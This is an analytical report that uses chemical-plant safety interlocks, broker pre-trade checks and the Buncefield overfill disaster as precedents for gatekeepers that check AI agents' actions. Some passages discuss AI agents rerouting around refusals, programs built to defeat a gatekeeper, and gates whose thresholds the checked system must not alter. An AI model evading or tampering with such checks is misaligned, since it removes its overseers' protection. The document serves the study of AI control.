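# Industrial Safety Interlocks and Pre-Trade Risk Checks as Precedents for AI Gatekeepers

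## What a safety gate does and what it means for its remit to stay bounded

A safety gate is a mechanism between a decision and its effect that can block the action or force a shutdown. Chemical plants use gates to stop equipment before it overflows, bursts or burns, and US stockbrokers use them to stop faulty orders before they reach an exchange. Both kinds have been in use long enough to leave a record of rules, accidents and fines. That record is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because researchers propose similar gates to check what AI systems do.

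When a tank is filling with petrol from a pipeline, a gauge shows how full it is, and the operators or the plant's ordinary control computer stop the flow at the right level. A separate switch sits near the top. If the liquid reaches it, the switch trips a relay that closes the inlet valve, whatever the gauge shows. According to *An automated overfill prevention system is isolated from other systems*, a trade-press article in OGN, the oil industry's standard on tank overfill also recognises a manual version, which sets off an alarm and leaves the staff to close the valve themselves. Only the automatic version is a gate in the full sense, because the manual one just gives a warning.

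A broker's gate checks numbers. Matrix Executions (2022), a US broker, multiplies an order's price by its number of shares and rejects the order if the result exceeds a set maximum. Suppose the maximum is $5 million, and a trader who wants 1,000 shares at $50 types 1,000,000 by mistake. The order would be worth $50 million instead of $50,000, so the computer rejects it before it reaches the market. Checking afterwards would often be too late. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In the two minutes it might take someone to notice, the program would send $720 million of orders.

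A demand is an occasion on which the gate must act to prevent harm, such as when liquid reaches the switch or an oversized order reaches the broker's computer. A safe state is a condition in which the hazard is absent or tolerable, such as a closed valve for the tank or an unsent order for the broker. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, warns in its definition of the term in *Functional Safety* (2003) that some processes are safe only while something continues to control them, so simply stopping them is not enough. Stopping can be wrong in trading too, since the rejected order might have reduced a loss.

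Demands on an industrial gate, meaning occasions when it has to act, are supposed to be rare. In what the IEC calls demand mode, the failure of a safety function does harm only if the process or its ordinary control system also fails. If demands come more than about once a year, the IEC standard normally applies stricter criteria meant for functions in continuous use. Because demands are rare, a tank switch can be broken for months without anyone knowing, so plants run proof tests to find faults that normal running does not reveal.

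### Vetoing, forcing and choosing

Neither the switch nor the broker's check decides what the plant should make or what the trader should buy. Control engineers have a formal theory of this division of labour. Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, describe its classic form, in which a supervisor may enable or disable certain events and the plant determines which enabled event happens. They add a separate power, forcing, which lets the supervisor make one event happen ahead of the others. In one of their examples, a supervisor can force a plane to land within, say, fifteen minutes but cannot prevent it from landing, because it has to come down eventually.

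In these terms, the broker's check can only disable. The tank switch has some power to force an action, since it closes a valve, but engineers chose that action in advance and the switch can take no other. A controller chooses among many possible actions to reach a goal, such as a steady temperature or a good price. A gate that can choose its own remedy is closer to being a controller, so people have to ask the same questions about it, including whether it chooses well.

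A gate that can only veto actions cannot enforce every rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such monitors can enforce only rules that forbid something from ever happening, and only when any violation occurs at a definite moment. They cannot enforce even all of these rules. For example, they cannot guarantee that a user never waits more than a given number of seconds, because time keeps passing after the program halts. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives a similar example for AI agents that use software tools. A gate that sees one action at a time cannot enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. It cannot reverse a payment that has gone through, and blocking the payment would stop an agent that was about to confirm it. Anyone who wants a gate to ensure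 that required actions happen will therefore be tempted to give it more than a veto.

Letting a gate also replace a proposed action with another one may add less than it seems to. Ray proves that, among rules the gate can check without error, replacement does not let it enforce any additional ones. It can save users some lost work.

### The AI gatekeeper

An AI gatekeeper checks an AI system's proposed actions against a safety specification and blocks those that fail. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a research plan for the British funding agency ARIA, described one as "a targeted AI" that holds an autonomous agent to agreed limits "for a given application". ARIA has since shifted its aims, as Ammann explains in the plan's 2026 revision, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. Simpler gates need no AI. *NOMOS* (2026) presents a method for turning written policies into fixed checks on an agent's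 use of tools, and in *OperAItor* (2026) AI agents run a simulated chemical plant behind eleven traditional interlocks. These designs are attractive because the gate has a smaller job than the system it checks, so people can hope to understand the gate even where they do not understand the system. That advantage shrinks if the gate's job keeps growing. Plants and brokers have had to keep automatic gates to a defined job for years, under commercial pressure, and their successes and failures are the closest thing to evidence about whether AI developers could do the same.

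### Four questions about a gate

The same four questions apply to every case, industrial, financial or AI:

1. Which actions does the gate cover?
2. Which harms does it check for?
3. What may it do?
4. Who may change it?

People set a gate's remit by deciding which actions it checks, which harms it is meant to prevent and how it may intervene. They should also decide who may change the gate, because anyone who can move its limits can change what it does in practice without changing its stated remit.

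Coverage is hard to establish. Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program must send no messages after reading a file. The rule holds only if someone finds every way to send a message, and there may be many, some of them buried deep in the system. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes the same problem with laboratory instruments, where a lock in one layer of software does not stop programs that connect directly to the instrument's control system. Similarly, a tank's switch would not stop flow through a second inlet pipe.

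The IEC ties each safety function to a specific hazardous event, and the tank switch measures one physical quantity, but not every harm can be reduced to a quantity. Ray imagines an email and payments assistant under several rules. One caps the total it may transfer to any recipient in a day, which a gate can check by adding up the transfers. Another forbids it to email personal information to people who are not on an approved list. To enforce that rule, the gate depends on a judge, probably another AI model, that will sometimes be wrong. Ray shows that, for any given rate of missed violations, no rule using the same information can reduce the rate of wrongly blocked actions below a certain minimum. The SEC's rule for brokers, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), covers both kinds of harm, since it requires limits on price and size and also compliance with "all regulatory requirements".

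A description of a gate's remit should include what happens when the gate itself breaks, a detail that is easy to leave out. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) inspect an AI agent's tool calls and either allow or reject them. If a gate's own code crashes, the system logs the error and lets the call through. The designers reasonably wanted to keep bugs in the gate from blocking good actions, but this choice means that such bugs also remove the protection.

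Sources from quite different fields agree that the party being checked should not be able to change the gate. The agents in *OperAItor* cannot alter the interlocks' thresholds or bypass their commands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks for shutdown mechanisms that operate outside an AI agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. The SEC's rule puts the checks under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. These restrictions do not settle what the gate's owner may do to it, and owners often have reasons to loosen a gate that stops profitable work.

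### Growth and erosion

Remit growth means that a gate is assigned more actions, harms or interventions. Remit erosion means that bypasses, loose limits, exclusions or poor maintenance reduce what the gate covers in practice, while its assigned job stays the same on paper.

Erosion is usually the easier of the two to recognise. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, lists examples in its *Market Access Rule*. Some firms exclude certain types of order, such as limit-on-close orders, from the checks that should catch mistakes. These firms still have a check, and their written procedures may still describe it, but it no longer covers every order.

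Whether a gate's remit has grown depends on what people assigned to the gate and how they use it. Many brokers compare an order's price with the current market price, but a market order accepts whatever price is available, so it has no price to compare. For large market orders, FINRA's *Market Access Controls* commends a check that compares the order's size with the security's average daily volume. If the gate was assigned to stop "erroneous orders", this check is a better way of doing the same job. But if the check is also used to stop intended orders because they would move the market, the remit has grown to cover a new harm, even though the code might be the same.

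A gate's remit can grow and erode at the same time. A broker might add a check on market impact in the same year that it exempts a favoured order type from the older checks. Growth may also cause erosion, because every added check will sometimes stop a legitimate order, and staff who are tired of releasing good orders have a motive to raise the limits or bypass the checks. FINRA describes it as challenging to balance catching errors against unduly inhibiting trading. Only evidence from particular cases can establish whether growth has in fact led to erosion.

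### A bounded gate can still fail

A safety gate can have a well-bounded remit and still fail to do its job. *Overfill of vapour recovery units* describes an incident investigated by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in which a unit that captures vapour with carbon and an absorbent liquid was overfilled. The unit had an overfill prevention system with a clear and narrow purpose, but that system depended on the ordinary control system. When the control system failed, it held the liquid's inlet and outlet valves open and disabled the overfill protection at the same time, and the liquid flowed through the unit and out of the air stack.

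A gate that blocks everything prevents every forbidden action but is useless. Ray therefore requires an effective gate to be both sound and transparent. A gate is sound if it never lets through a sequence of actions that breaks the rule, and transparent if it never blocks or alters an action in a sequence that complies.

Results from *NOMOS* show why one number is not enough to judge a gate. In a test set in an airline, under ten rules, an agent built on a Llama model ran without a gate and broke the rules in 359 of its 413 state-changing actions, or 86.9%. With the gate, it completed only 28 such actions across 250 runs, and 2 of them broke the rules, or 7.1%. That is a large improvement, although with so few actions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 23%. The gate also refused 250 attempts. Some of those refusals were surely correct, given how the agent behaved without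 the gate. But the gate stepped in about once per run, whereas the tank switch waits years for a demand. It was restraining an agent that otherwise broke the rules most of the time, and it could not make that agent competent.

Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that some wrongful refusals are unavoidable for one important class of gate. In this class, the gatekeeper reads a program before it runs and must never admit one that performs a forbidden operation. For example, a program might try to solve a puzzle and open a safe if it succeeds. The program is harmless exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and no procedure can establish that for every unsolvable puzzle. So a gatekeeper that never admits a dangerous program must turn away some harmless ones or keep them waiting.

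Pérez-Acle avoids the problem by requiring less of the gatekeeper. Let P be the set of all permitted programs and O the smaller set that the gatekeeper is obliged to let through. The gatekeeper then needs only to admit a set of programs A such that O ⊆ A ⊆ P. If O is simple enough, for instance programs of one easily recognised form, a gatekeeper can do this without error. The same approach is useful for any bounded remit, which should state what must get through as well as what must not.

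The difficulty rarely arises by chance. Among 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught all of them. The difficulty arises when someone writes a program to beat the gatekeeper, such as one that computes the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then does the opposite. An AI agent, unlike petrol in a tank, might do something similar. Even without intending to beat the gatekeeper, it can respond to a refusal by trying another route, so Ray warns that records of ungated runs may not predict how a gate will perform once it is in place.

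### How the cases were chosen

Process plants and US brokers make good precedents because a standard or regulation in each field defines the gate's job, so later events can be compared with it. The cases were also chosen for their detailed public records, and they differ in what went wrong. At the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005, an interlock could not act, while the Triton attack of 2017 targeted the safety controllers themselves. Knight Capital's checks in 2012 did not cover the harmful orders, and at Citigroup in 2022 a trader could override the warnings. High-integrity pressure protection, in which interlocks take over work from relief valves, is included as a possible example of a gate's remit growing rather than as a single disaster.

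Most of these cases are famous because something failed. An explosion leads to an inquiry and a fine to a published order, but a switch that closes its valve on time leaves at most a line in a maintenance log. Disasters and penalties therefore over-represent failure. They can show how gates fail but not how often, because nobody counts the times a gate worked. They probably also over-represent erosion relative to growth, because erosion can end in an accident that investigators write up, while a gate that takes on new work without failing gives them no reason to investigate. Evidence of growth has to come mainly from successive editions of standards and from what regulators ask for over the years.

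## The IEC standards: how a safety interlock is given a fixed job

Two IEC standards govern most safety interlocks in process plants. IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industry, which the IEC says includes chemicals, oil and gas, paper, pharmaceuticals, food and non-nuclear power. Roughly, a manufacturer that designs a new safety controller follows 61508, and a company that buys the controller and connects it to a tank follows 61511. The buyer must follow 61508 for unusual work, such as writing safety software in a general-purpose language like C.

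Neither standard is a law, and national regulations take precedence over 61511 where the two overlap. But regulators do rely on 61511. The Health and Safety Executive has identified it as good practice, according to *Functional Safety When Linking a Machine to a Process* (2016), a guide from the 61508 Association, a British industry group.

IEC (2010) published the second and current edition of 61508 in April 2010. A third is nearly ready. IEC (2025) put a draft to a vote in February 2025, and voting on the final text, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The current edition of 61511 is also the second, published in 2016 and amended in 2017. IEC still included it in the full set of 61511 documents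 issued in February 2026.

The editions of 61511 show little sign that the interlock's remit has grown. The 2016 edition added requirements on managing changes and assessing security risks, among others, but IEC's list of significant changes since the first edition in 2003 contains no new kind of action for an interlock to take. The additions mostly concern how people specify, build and look after interlocks.

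### From a hazard to a closed valve

IEC 61511 organises the work as a safety lifecycle, a sequence of steps from the first study of a plant's hazards to the removal of the interlock. The 2003 and 2016 editions have the same main steps. The petrol tank from the earlier example illustrates these steps below, with imaginary figures.

The first step is a hazard analysis. A team of process engineers, instrument engineers and risk specialists lists the ways the tank could overflow, such as a gauge that sticks or an operator who misreads it. They estimate how often each would happen and how much harm would follow, during start-up and maintenance as well as normal running. IEC limits how far they may trust the plant's ordinary control system, the basic process control system (BPCS). Unless the BPCS itself meets the standard, they must assume that it fails dangerously at least 10⁻⁵ times an hour,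 or about once in eleven years. Suppose they add the other causes and conclude that the tank would overflow once every ten years without further protection.

The company then has to decide how rare an overflow must be, because neither standard gives a figure. According to the 61508 Association, a company must define the risk it will tolerate and also show that it has made the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. If this company settles on one overflow in 2,000 years, it needs to cut the frequency by a factor of 200.

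The next step, allocation, divides that factor among protection layers, which are independent safeguards such as alarms, relief valves, interlocks and walls around tanks. IEC prefers a process that is safe by design, with protective systems for the remaining risk. An operator responding to an alarm could count as one layer, but not if the alarm relies on the gauge whose failure caused the overfilling. A BPCS that does not meet the standard cannot count for a factor of 10 or more. Suppose the team finds no other layer it can rely on, so an interlock must provide the whole factor of 200.

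The interlock now has one formally defined job, called a safety instrumented function (SIF), which is to close the inlet valve when the tank is too full. The sensor, logic solver and valve that do this make up the safety instrumented system (SIS). The factor of 200 also determines how reliable the function must be, which IEC 61511 expresses as one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). This function needs SIL 2. If it had needed SIL 4, the strictest level, the standard would have required the team to consider changing the process or adding other layers, because such reliability is hard to achieve and maintain. This requirement is useful because it discourages a company from relying on one interlock for most of its safety.

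The team writes all this into a safety requirements specification. The 2003 edition lists 27 things for it to cover. For the tank, they include the liquid level that triggers the interlock, the safe state, how long the valve may take to close, the expected rate of demands, the interval between tests, and the rules for bypassing the interlock and restoring it afterwards. Engineers must also look for safe states that become dangerous when they occur together. One interlock may safely divert the flow from an overfull tank to an emergency tank, but if several do so at once, the emergency tank may overflow.

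Designers then choose the equipment and connect it. Several IEC design rules restrict who can interfere with the interlock. Operators must not be able to change its program from their screens, and bypass switches need key locks or passwords. Once the interlock closes the valve, the valve normally stays closed until someone resets the system.

Other design rules cover a breakdown of the interlock itself. If a test reveals a dangerous fault in a part that has no backup, the company must either bring the tank to its safe state or repair the part within a planned time. Until the repair is done, it must use other measures that reduce the risk by at least as much as the interlock did.

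Before any petrol arrives, engineers validate the installed system, which means checking that it meets the specification in all respects. An assessment team must also confirm that the company has acted on the hazard analysis, trained its staff and written its operating and emergency procedures. At least one senior member of that team must come from outside the project's design team, but may work for the same company.

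Once the tank is in use, the company runs regular proof tests to find hidden faults. In a full test, the tester raises the liquid at the sensor and checks that the valve stops the flow. IEC also requires the company to compare the actual rates of demands and dangerous failures with those assumed at the start. If the interlock has to act three times in its first year, instead of the assumed once in ten years, a factor of 200 is far too small, even if it worked every time.

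Any change other than a like-for-like replacement must go through a review and approval procedure. A modification starts from revised safety requirements, and if a software change affects an earlier step, engineers have to re-examine that step and the ones that follow. To make the interlock also stop a pump at a nearby tank, the company would have to identify the hazard, decide that an interlock was the right protection, and then specify, build, validate and test the new function.

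Three steps fix the interlock's job. The hazard analysis identifies the harm, the allocation assigns that harm to an interlock, and the specification sets out what the interlock measures and does. Change control then protects those decisions. Validation and proof tests compare the equipment with the specification, so they are unlikely to reveal a hazard that the specification left out.

The interlock's job is fixed only in the sense that changing it requires a documented reason. IEC 61511 does not limit how many functions one safety instrumented system (SIS) may perform. It also does not specify who must carry out its requirements, so the company that wants a change may also approve it. The third edition of IEC 61508 partly addresses this by introducing requirements on how independent the people who check the work must be.

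### Keeping the interlock separate

An interlock is of little use if the fault that makes a tank overfill also disables the interlock, as happened in the vapour recovery unit that the Health and Safety Executive investigated. IEC therefore requires a basic process control system (BPCS) that does not meet the standard to be separate from the safety instrumented system (SIS), and independent enough of it that the BPCS cannot compromise the safety functions.

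That wording allows the two systems to exchange data and even share a sensor or valve. Suppose that one gauge served both the tank's control system and its interlock. If the gauge stuck at a low reading, that single fault would cause the control system to overfill the tank and also keep the interlock from stopping it. IEC allows this kind of sharing only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Shared equipment can also give an attacker a way in, a concern that became much more pressing after the Triton attack on safety controllers in 2017.

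The SIS may also perform non-safety functions, such as making a shutdown more orderly or a restart faster. But any hardware or software that could harm a safety function, whether in normal operation or after a fault, then counts as part of the SIS and must meet the requirements for the highest SIL in the system. Suppose managers want the tank's logic solver to produce a daily report on petrol deliveries. If a bug in the reporting code could stall the logic solver, programmers would have to develop that code to SIL 2 standards. Running the report on an ordinary computer would be much cheaper. The IEC advises companies to separate safety and non-safety functions wherever practicable, and the 61508 Association finds the same strong recommendation in all the functional safety standards it compares.

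The rule should therefore make one kind of remit growth harder, namely the gradual addition of convenient features unrelated to safety. Engineers can avoid the extra burden by showing that the added function cannot interfere with the safety functions. This exception is sensible, but it makes the protection only as good as their analysis.

The rule probably does much less to discourage new safety functions. A plant that has already paid for a SIL 2 logic solver can add another SIL 2 function for the price of a sensor, a valve and the engineering work, which may well be less than the price of separate protection. The new function need not protect people, because companies may also use 61511 to protect assets such as an expensive pump. The hazard analysis is the main restraint on adding functions, but it can just as easily justify a new one.

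### How reliable the interlock must be

For a function that rarely has to act, such as the tank's, each SIL corresponds to a range for the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg), which is the chance that the function fails when it is needed. The risk reduction factor is one divided by PFDavg, so an interlock that fails on one demand in 200 makes overflows 200 times rarer.

| Level | PFDavg | Risk reduction factor |
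|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

For a single chain of sensor, logic solver and valve, known as a channel, an engineer can estimate PFDavg in a few lines. Let λ be the number of dangerous failures per hour that stay hidden until a proof test, and let T be the number of hours between tests. Assume that λ is constant, that each test finds every fault and that repairs are immediate. The chance that the channel has failed by a time t after the last test is 1 − e^(−λt). When λt is small, this is very close to λt, so the chance rises in a straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. A demand might come at any moment in between, so the relevant figure is the average:

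PFDavg ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

In other words, a hidden fault begins, on average, halfway between two tests and lasts for half the interval.

Suppose the tank's channel has λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one hidden dangerous failure in about 114 years. With a test every year, T is 8,760 hours, and PFDavg is 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or about 4.4 × 10⁻³, which is within the SIL 2 band. The risk reduction factor is about 228, slightly more than the 200 the company needs, so the tank should overflow about once in 2,280 years.

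The result depends heavily on how often and how well the company tests the interlock. If the company tested it every three years instead, PFDavg would rise to about 1.3 × 10⁻², which is only good enough for SIL 1. If the yearly test found only 90% of faults, and the rest remained until the company replaced the equipment after ten years, PFDavg over the ten years would be about 8.3 × 10⁻³. This is still in the SIL 2 band, but the risk reduction factor would be only 120, so the interlock would no longer meet the company's own target. Any time the interlock spends bypassed raises PFDavg further.

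### Adding a second channel

The company could install a second, identical channel and let either one close the valves. If the channels failed independently, the chance that both had failed by time t would be about (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3, or about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, over the interval. (Squaring the single-channel average would give (λT)²/4, which is too low because the two channels' failure probabilities peak together, just before a test.) On these figures, two SIL 2 channels would reach the SIL 4 band.

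In practice, one event can disable both channels. IEC defines common-cause failures as failures of different devices that result from a single event and are not consequences of each other. Causes include heat, humidity, corrosion, design errors and human mistakes. Sticky residue might jam both of the tank's level switches, or one technician might set both too high.

Suppose that 5% of each channel's hidden dangerous failures are of this kind. The second channel gives no protection against these failures, so they contribute 0.05 × λT/2, or about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. The other 95% contribute (0.95λT)²/3, or about 0.2 × 10⁻⁴. The total is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, and common causes account for nine-tenths of it. PFDavg is still 18 times lower than with one channel, but nearly ten times higher than if the channels were independent.

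A third identical channel would hardly help. If the same 5% of failures disabled all three, PFDavg would only fall to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. The company would gain more by making the channels less alike, perhaps with a different type of sensor in each. IEC tells engineers to consider diversity and physical separation when they assess whether different protection layers could fail together, and the same reasoning applies to two channels within one layer.

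The two-channel result therefore depends heavily on the 5% estimate. If the true share were 10%, PFDavg would nearly double, to about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴. In the third edition of 61508, part 2 adds requirements on common-cause failures, and part 6 adds methods for estimating their share in circuit boards and complex chips.

### What the number leaves out

On the arithmetic alone, one channel reaches SIL 2 and two channels reach SIL 3, but neither design qualifies yet because 61511 also sets a minimum number of faults that the equipment must tolerate. In the 2003 edition, the sensors and valves of a SIL 2 function normally had to keep working after one dangerous fault, and those of a SIL 3 function after two. Both the single-channel and two-channel interlocks would have failed this requirement unless their devices had a suitable record of earlier use and met some further conditions, which would have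 lowered the minimum by one. IEC explains that it set these minimums because designers make many assumptions and failure rates are uncertain. In the 2016 edition, IEC changed the minimums and advised users to review them carefully.

A more serious limitation is that PFDavg covers only random hardware failures, such as those from wear and corrosion. Systematic failures have a definite cause, often a mistake in the specification, the design or the software, and they continue until someone corrects that cause. The IEC considers them impossible to quantify statistically, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. IEC 61511 is instead meant to prevent them through measures such as competent staff, independent reviews, careful programming and testing.

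An error in the specification can make an interlock useless even when every part works. Suppose the pipeline delivers 900 cubic metres an hour, or 15 a minute, and the valve takes two minutes to close. If the specification leaves room for only 10 cubic metres above the sensor, the tank will overflow on every demand. The calculated PFDavg will still be 4.4 × 10⁻³, because the sensor, logic solver and valve are as reliable as before. A software fault can be just as damaging, and a second channel does not protect against it if both channels run the same program.

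Attacks do not fit the calculation either. The PFDavg formula assumes that faults occur at random and independently of demands, but an attacker can disable the interlock and then overfill the tank. The 2016 edition of 61511 requires companies to assess security risks. The third edition of 61508 requires them to consider security in the hazard analysis, but IEC otherwise leaves requirements on deliberate attacks to other standards.

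The third edition of IEC 61508 distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability of a piece of equipment, which measures how well its makers have guarded against systematic failures. IEC intends this to prevent the common misunderstanding that buying equipment with a high rating by itself gives a plant a function of that level. The new edition also clarifies where AI stands in its scope. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 covered AI only briefly, barring it from general-purpose logic solvers that companies adapted for SIL 2 functions.

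### The cost of a false alarm

The interlock can also fail in the opposite direction, by closing the valve when the tank is not too full. This is called a spurious trip. The IEC classes it as a safe failure because it does not stop the interlock from protecting the plant, but the delivery still stops, and staff have to find the fault, reset the system and start filling again. Restarting can carry its own risks, which is one reason the hazard analysis has to consider start-up as well as normal running. Frequent spurious trips also tempt staff to bypass the interlock.

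The safety requirements specification must therefore state the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips. The interlock's job is both to stop the flow when the level is too high and, with few exceptions, to leave the flow alone otherwise, much as Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper must let certain programs through.

The two requirements conflict. If each channel trips falsely once in 20 years and either of two channels can close the valves, there will be a false trip about once in ten years, as often as the team expected real demands. A common compromise is to install three channels and close the valves only when two of them agree, so that one faulty sensor cannot stop the delivery by itself. On the same assumptions, PFDavg is (0.95λT)² + 0.05 × λT/2, or about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, which is only slightly worse than with two channels. The company also has to buy and test a third set of equipment.

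### Functions that act often

PFDavg is a poor measure for a function that has to act frequently. If the tank needed its single-channel interlock ten times a year instead of once in ten years, multiplying ten demands by a PFDavg of 4.4 × 10⁻³ would give one overflow in about 23 years. But the interlock fails dangerously only once in about 114 years, and staff would presumably notice and repair the fault after the first overflow, so the tank could not overflow from this cause more often than the interlock fails.

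The stricter criteria that IEC normally applies to frequent demands are therefore based on dangerous failures per hour instead. SIL 1 covers rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The tank's interlock, at 10⁻⁶ per hour, falls just inside SIL 1 on this scale, although the same equipment reaches SIL 2 when demands are rare. Yearly tests don't help much when demands are frequent, because a demand will usually expose a fault before a test does.

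A broker's check that stops mistaken orders every week would have to be rated on the second scale, as would the frequently triggered gate in *NOMOS*. Even then, the rating would be of little use for assessing the errors in rules and software that are likely to cause most failures in both.

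## Buncefield 2005: an overfill interlock that could not act

Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, was much like the petrol tank in the earlier examples. It held six million litres and had a gauge, alarms and a separate high-level switch meant to close the valves on the incoming pipelines. Early on 11 December 2005, the gauge stuck, the switch did not respond and the tank overflowed. The explosion that followed may have been the largest ever in peacetime Europe.

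The official inquiry, the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, published its final report, *The Buncefield Incident*, in 2008, but criminal proceedings prevented it from disclosing some of the causes. The regulators, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency, acting together as the Competent Authority, disclosed those causes in *Buncefield* in 2011. Steel (2009) reconstructed the night almost minute by minute in *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors*, a High Court judgment on who should pay for the damage.

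### The night of 10–11 December

The oil company Total ran the site for a joint venture with Chevron. At about 18:50 on Saturday 10 December, its supervisors began to fill Tank 912 with unleaded petrol from a pipeline controlled from another terminal. The delivery was 8,400 cubic metres, but the tank had room for only 4,971 below its high alarm, so the supervisors would have to switch the flow to another tank before morning.

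Shortly after 03:00 the gauge stuck at 12.188 metres, while petrol kept arriving at about 550 cubic metres an hour. By 03:34 the petrol had passed the levels for the high alarm (12.630 metres) and the high-high alarm (12.730 metres). Neither sounded, because both depended on the stuck gauge, as did a third alarm that supervisors could set themselves. The switch did not depend on the gauge and should have closed the valves at 13.114 metres. At the rate the tank was filling, the petrol reached that height shortly before 04:00. By Steel's account the tank began to overflow at 05:20, so a working switch would have closed the valves more than an hour before that.

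The petrol broke into droplets as it fell from the roof vents, and the evaporating fuel chilled the damp air into a white mist. A tanker driver reported the mist and a strong smell at 05:50. Three minutes later, the pipeline's controllers raised the flow to about 900 cubic metres an hour without telling the supervisors. When the supervisors tried to stop the flow into Tank 912, they diverted the wrong pipeline. The vapour cloud exploded at 06:01, probably because of a spark from a firewater pump that had started with the fire alarm. According to the Competent Authority, more than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped by then.

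The explosion injured 43 people. Steel described none of the injuries as serious, although the Competent Authority noted in 2011 that some people had still not fully recovered. Nobody died, but the industrial estate next door, where about 16,500 people worked, was nearly empty only because it was early on a Sunday. The explosion destroyed the premises of 20 businesses and left those of another 60 unusable. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days, and fuel and firefighting foam seeped into an aquifer. Claims exceeded £750 million, and the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Twenty Years Since Buncefield* (2026) gives an estimate of more than £1 billion for the total losses.

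### A gauge that stuck every week

The gauge had stuck 14 times, about once a week, since 31 August 2005, when the tank returned to service after maintenance. Supervisors often freed the gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called in Motherwell Control Systems, the maintenance contractor, whose engineers never identified the cause. Because the quick fixes worked, supervisors did not enter the failures in the defects log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

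The lowest failure rate that IEC 61511 lets a company assume for an ordinary control system is about one failure in eleven years. The gauge was failing more than 500 times as often. Most of the failures did no harm because somebody noticed them, but they were not easy to notice. The control room had one screen for all the tank gauges, and it could show only one tank fully at a time. On the night of the accident, the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. The supervisors also had no direct reading of the flow from the pipeline, and the emergency stop button on their screen had never worked because nobody had connected it.

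### How a test could disable the switch

A lid floated on the petrol inside the tank. When it rose far enough, it lifted a weight hanging from the switch, which raised a magnet and triggered the shutdown. Technicians could test the switch without overfilling the tank by raising a lever on the outside, which had the same effect as lifting the weight. The lever could also move down, because the same model could serve as a low-level switch. On a high-level switch, the lowered position had no use and disabled the switch completely.

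A padlock was necessary to keep the lever horizontal. Without it, a technician could leave the lever down after a test, or the lever could fall by itself. Motherwell installed the switch in July 2004 without the padlock, apparently because its staff thought the padlock only prevented tampering. When the switch was last serviced, in November 2005, the lever again had no padlock.

Further tests of this kind would not have revealed the problem, because raising the lever would set off the alarm regardless of where the lever had been before. The test therefore confirmed that the switch could work without showing whether it had been working before the test. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010), addressed to sites under Britain's major-accident regulations, warned that a disabled switch of this type "gives the appearance of functioning normally when tested".

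More frequent tests would not have helped either. Suppose technicians leave the lever down after one test in 100. The switch is then disabled 1% of the time on average, whether they test it every month or every year. Adding this 1% to the PFDavg of 4.4 × 10⁻³ from the earlier example gives about 1.4 × 10⁻², in the SIL 1 range. The standard formula, λT/2, assumes that each test leaves the equipment in working order.

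### What the companies knew

TAV Engineering, which made the switch, knew that hazardous sites used its products but did not tell buyers that the padlock was essential to safety. Apparently nobody at Motherwell knew that it was. The Competent Authority thought that Motherwell's staff were experienced enough that they should have known better, and that the company should have obtained the information from TAV. Nobody at the depot knew what the padlock was for either, although Total had enough expertise elsewhere in the company to find out.

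Total's staff did know about earlier failures. By the first week of April 2004 they knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank without one until Motherwell fitted a new switch on 1 July. Tank 911, which was very busy, operated without a working switch for at least nine months. HSE required the overfill protection to be live at all times, as the terminal's operations manager had reminded head office by email in January 2002.

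Wayne Vernon, a former HSE inspector who worked on the investigation, recalls in IChemE's *Loss Prevention Bulletin* (2025) that a surviving tank run by the same operator had no padlock on its switch, while all the switches on a neighbouring company's tanks had one. Vernon attributes the difference to safety culture. The neighbours may have fitted the padlocks only to prevent tampering, but they would still have kept the switches working.

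In 2010 a criminal court fined five companies about £4.35 million in all and ordered them to pay £4.08 million in costs. Total was fined £2.6 million, the joint venture £1.45 million, and TAV and Motherwell £1,000 each. The judge blamed slackness, inefficiency and complacency more than deliberate cost-cutting, although workers at the depot told Vernon that repeated cuts had reduced their numbers.

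### Filling until an alarm sounded

At Buncefield, alarms meant to warn staff that filling had gone wrong had become a routine part of filling. Records from the gauging system showed that the level reached the high alarm on more than 20% of occasions, and the manager who supervised the control room considered this acceptable because the tanks were often short of space. The American Petroleum Institute's guidance, which the parties in the civil case accepted as best practice, warned against using high-level detectors or automatic shutdowns to control routine filling.

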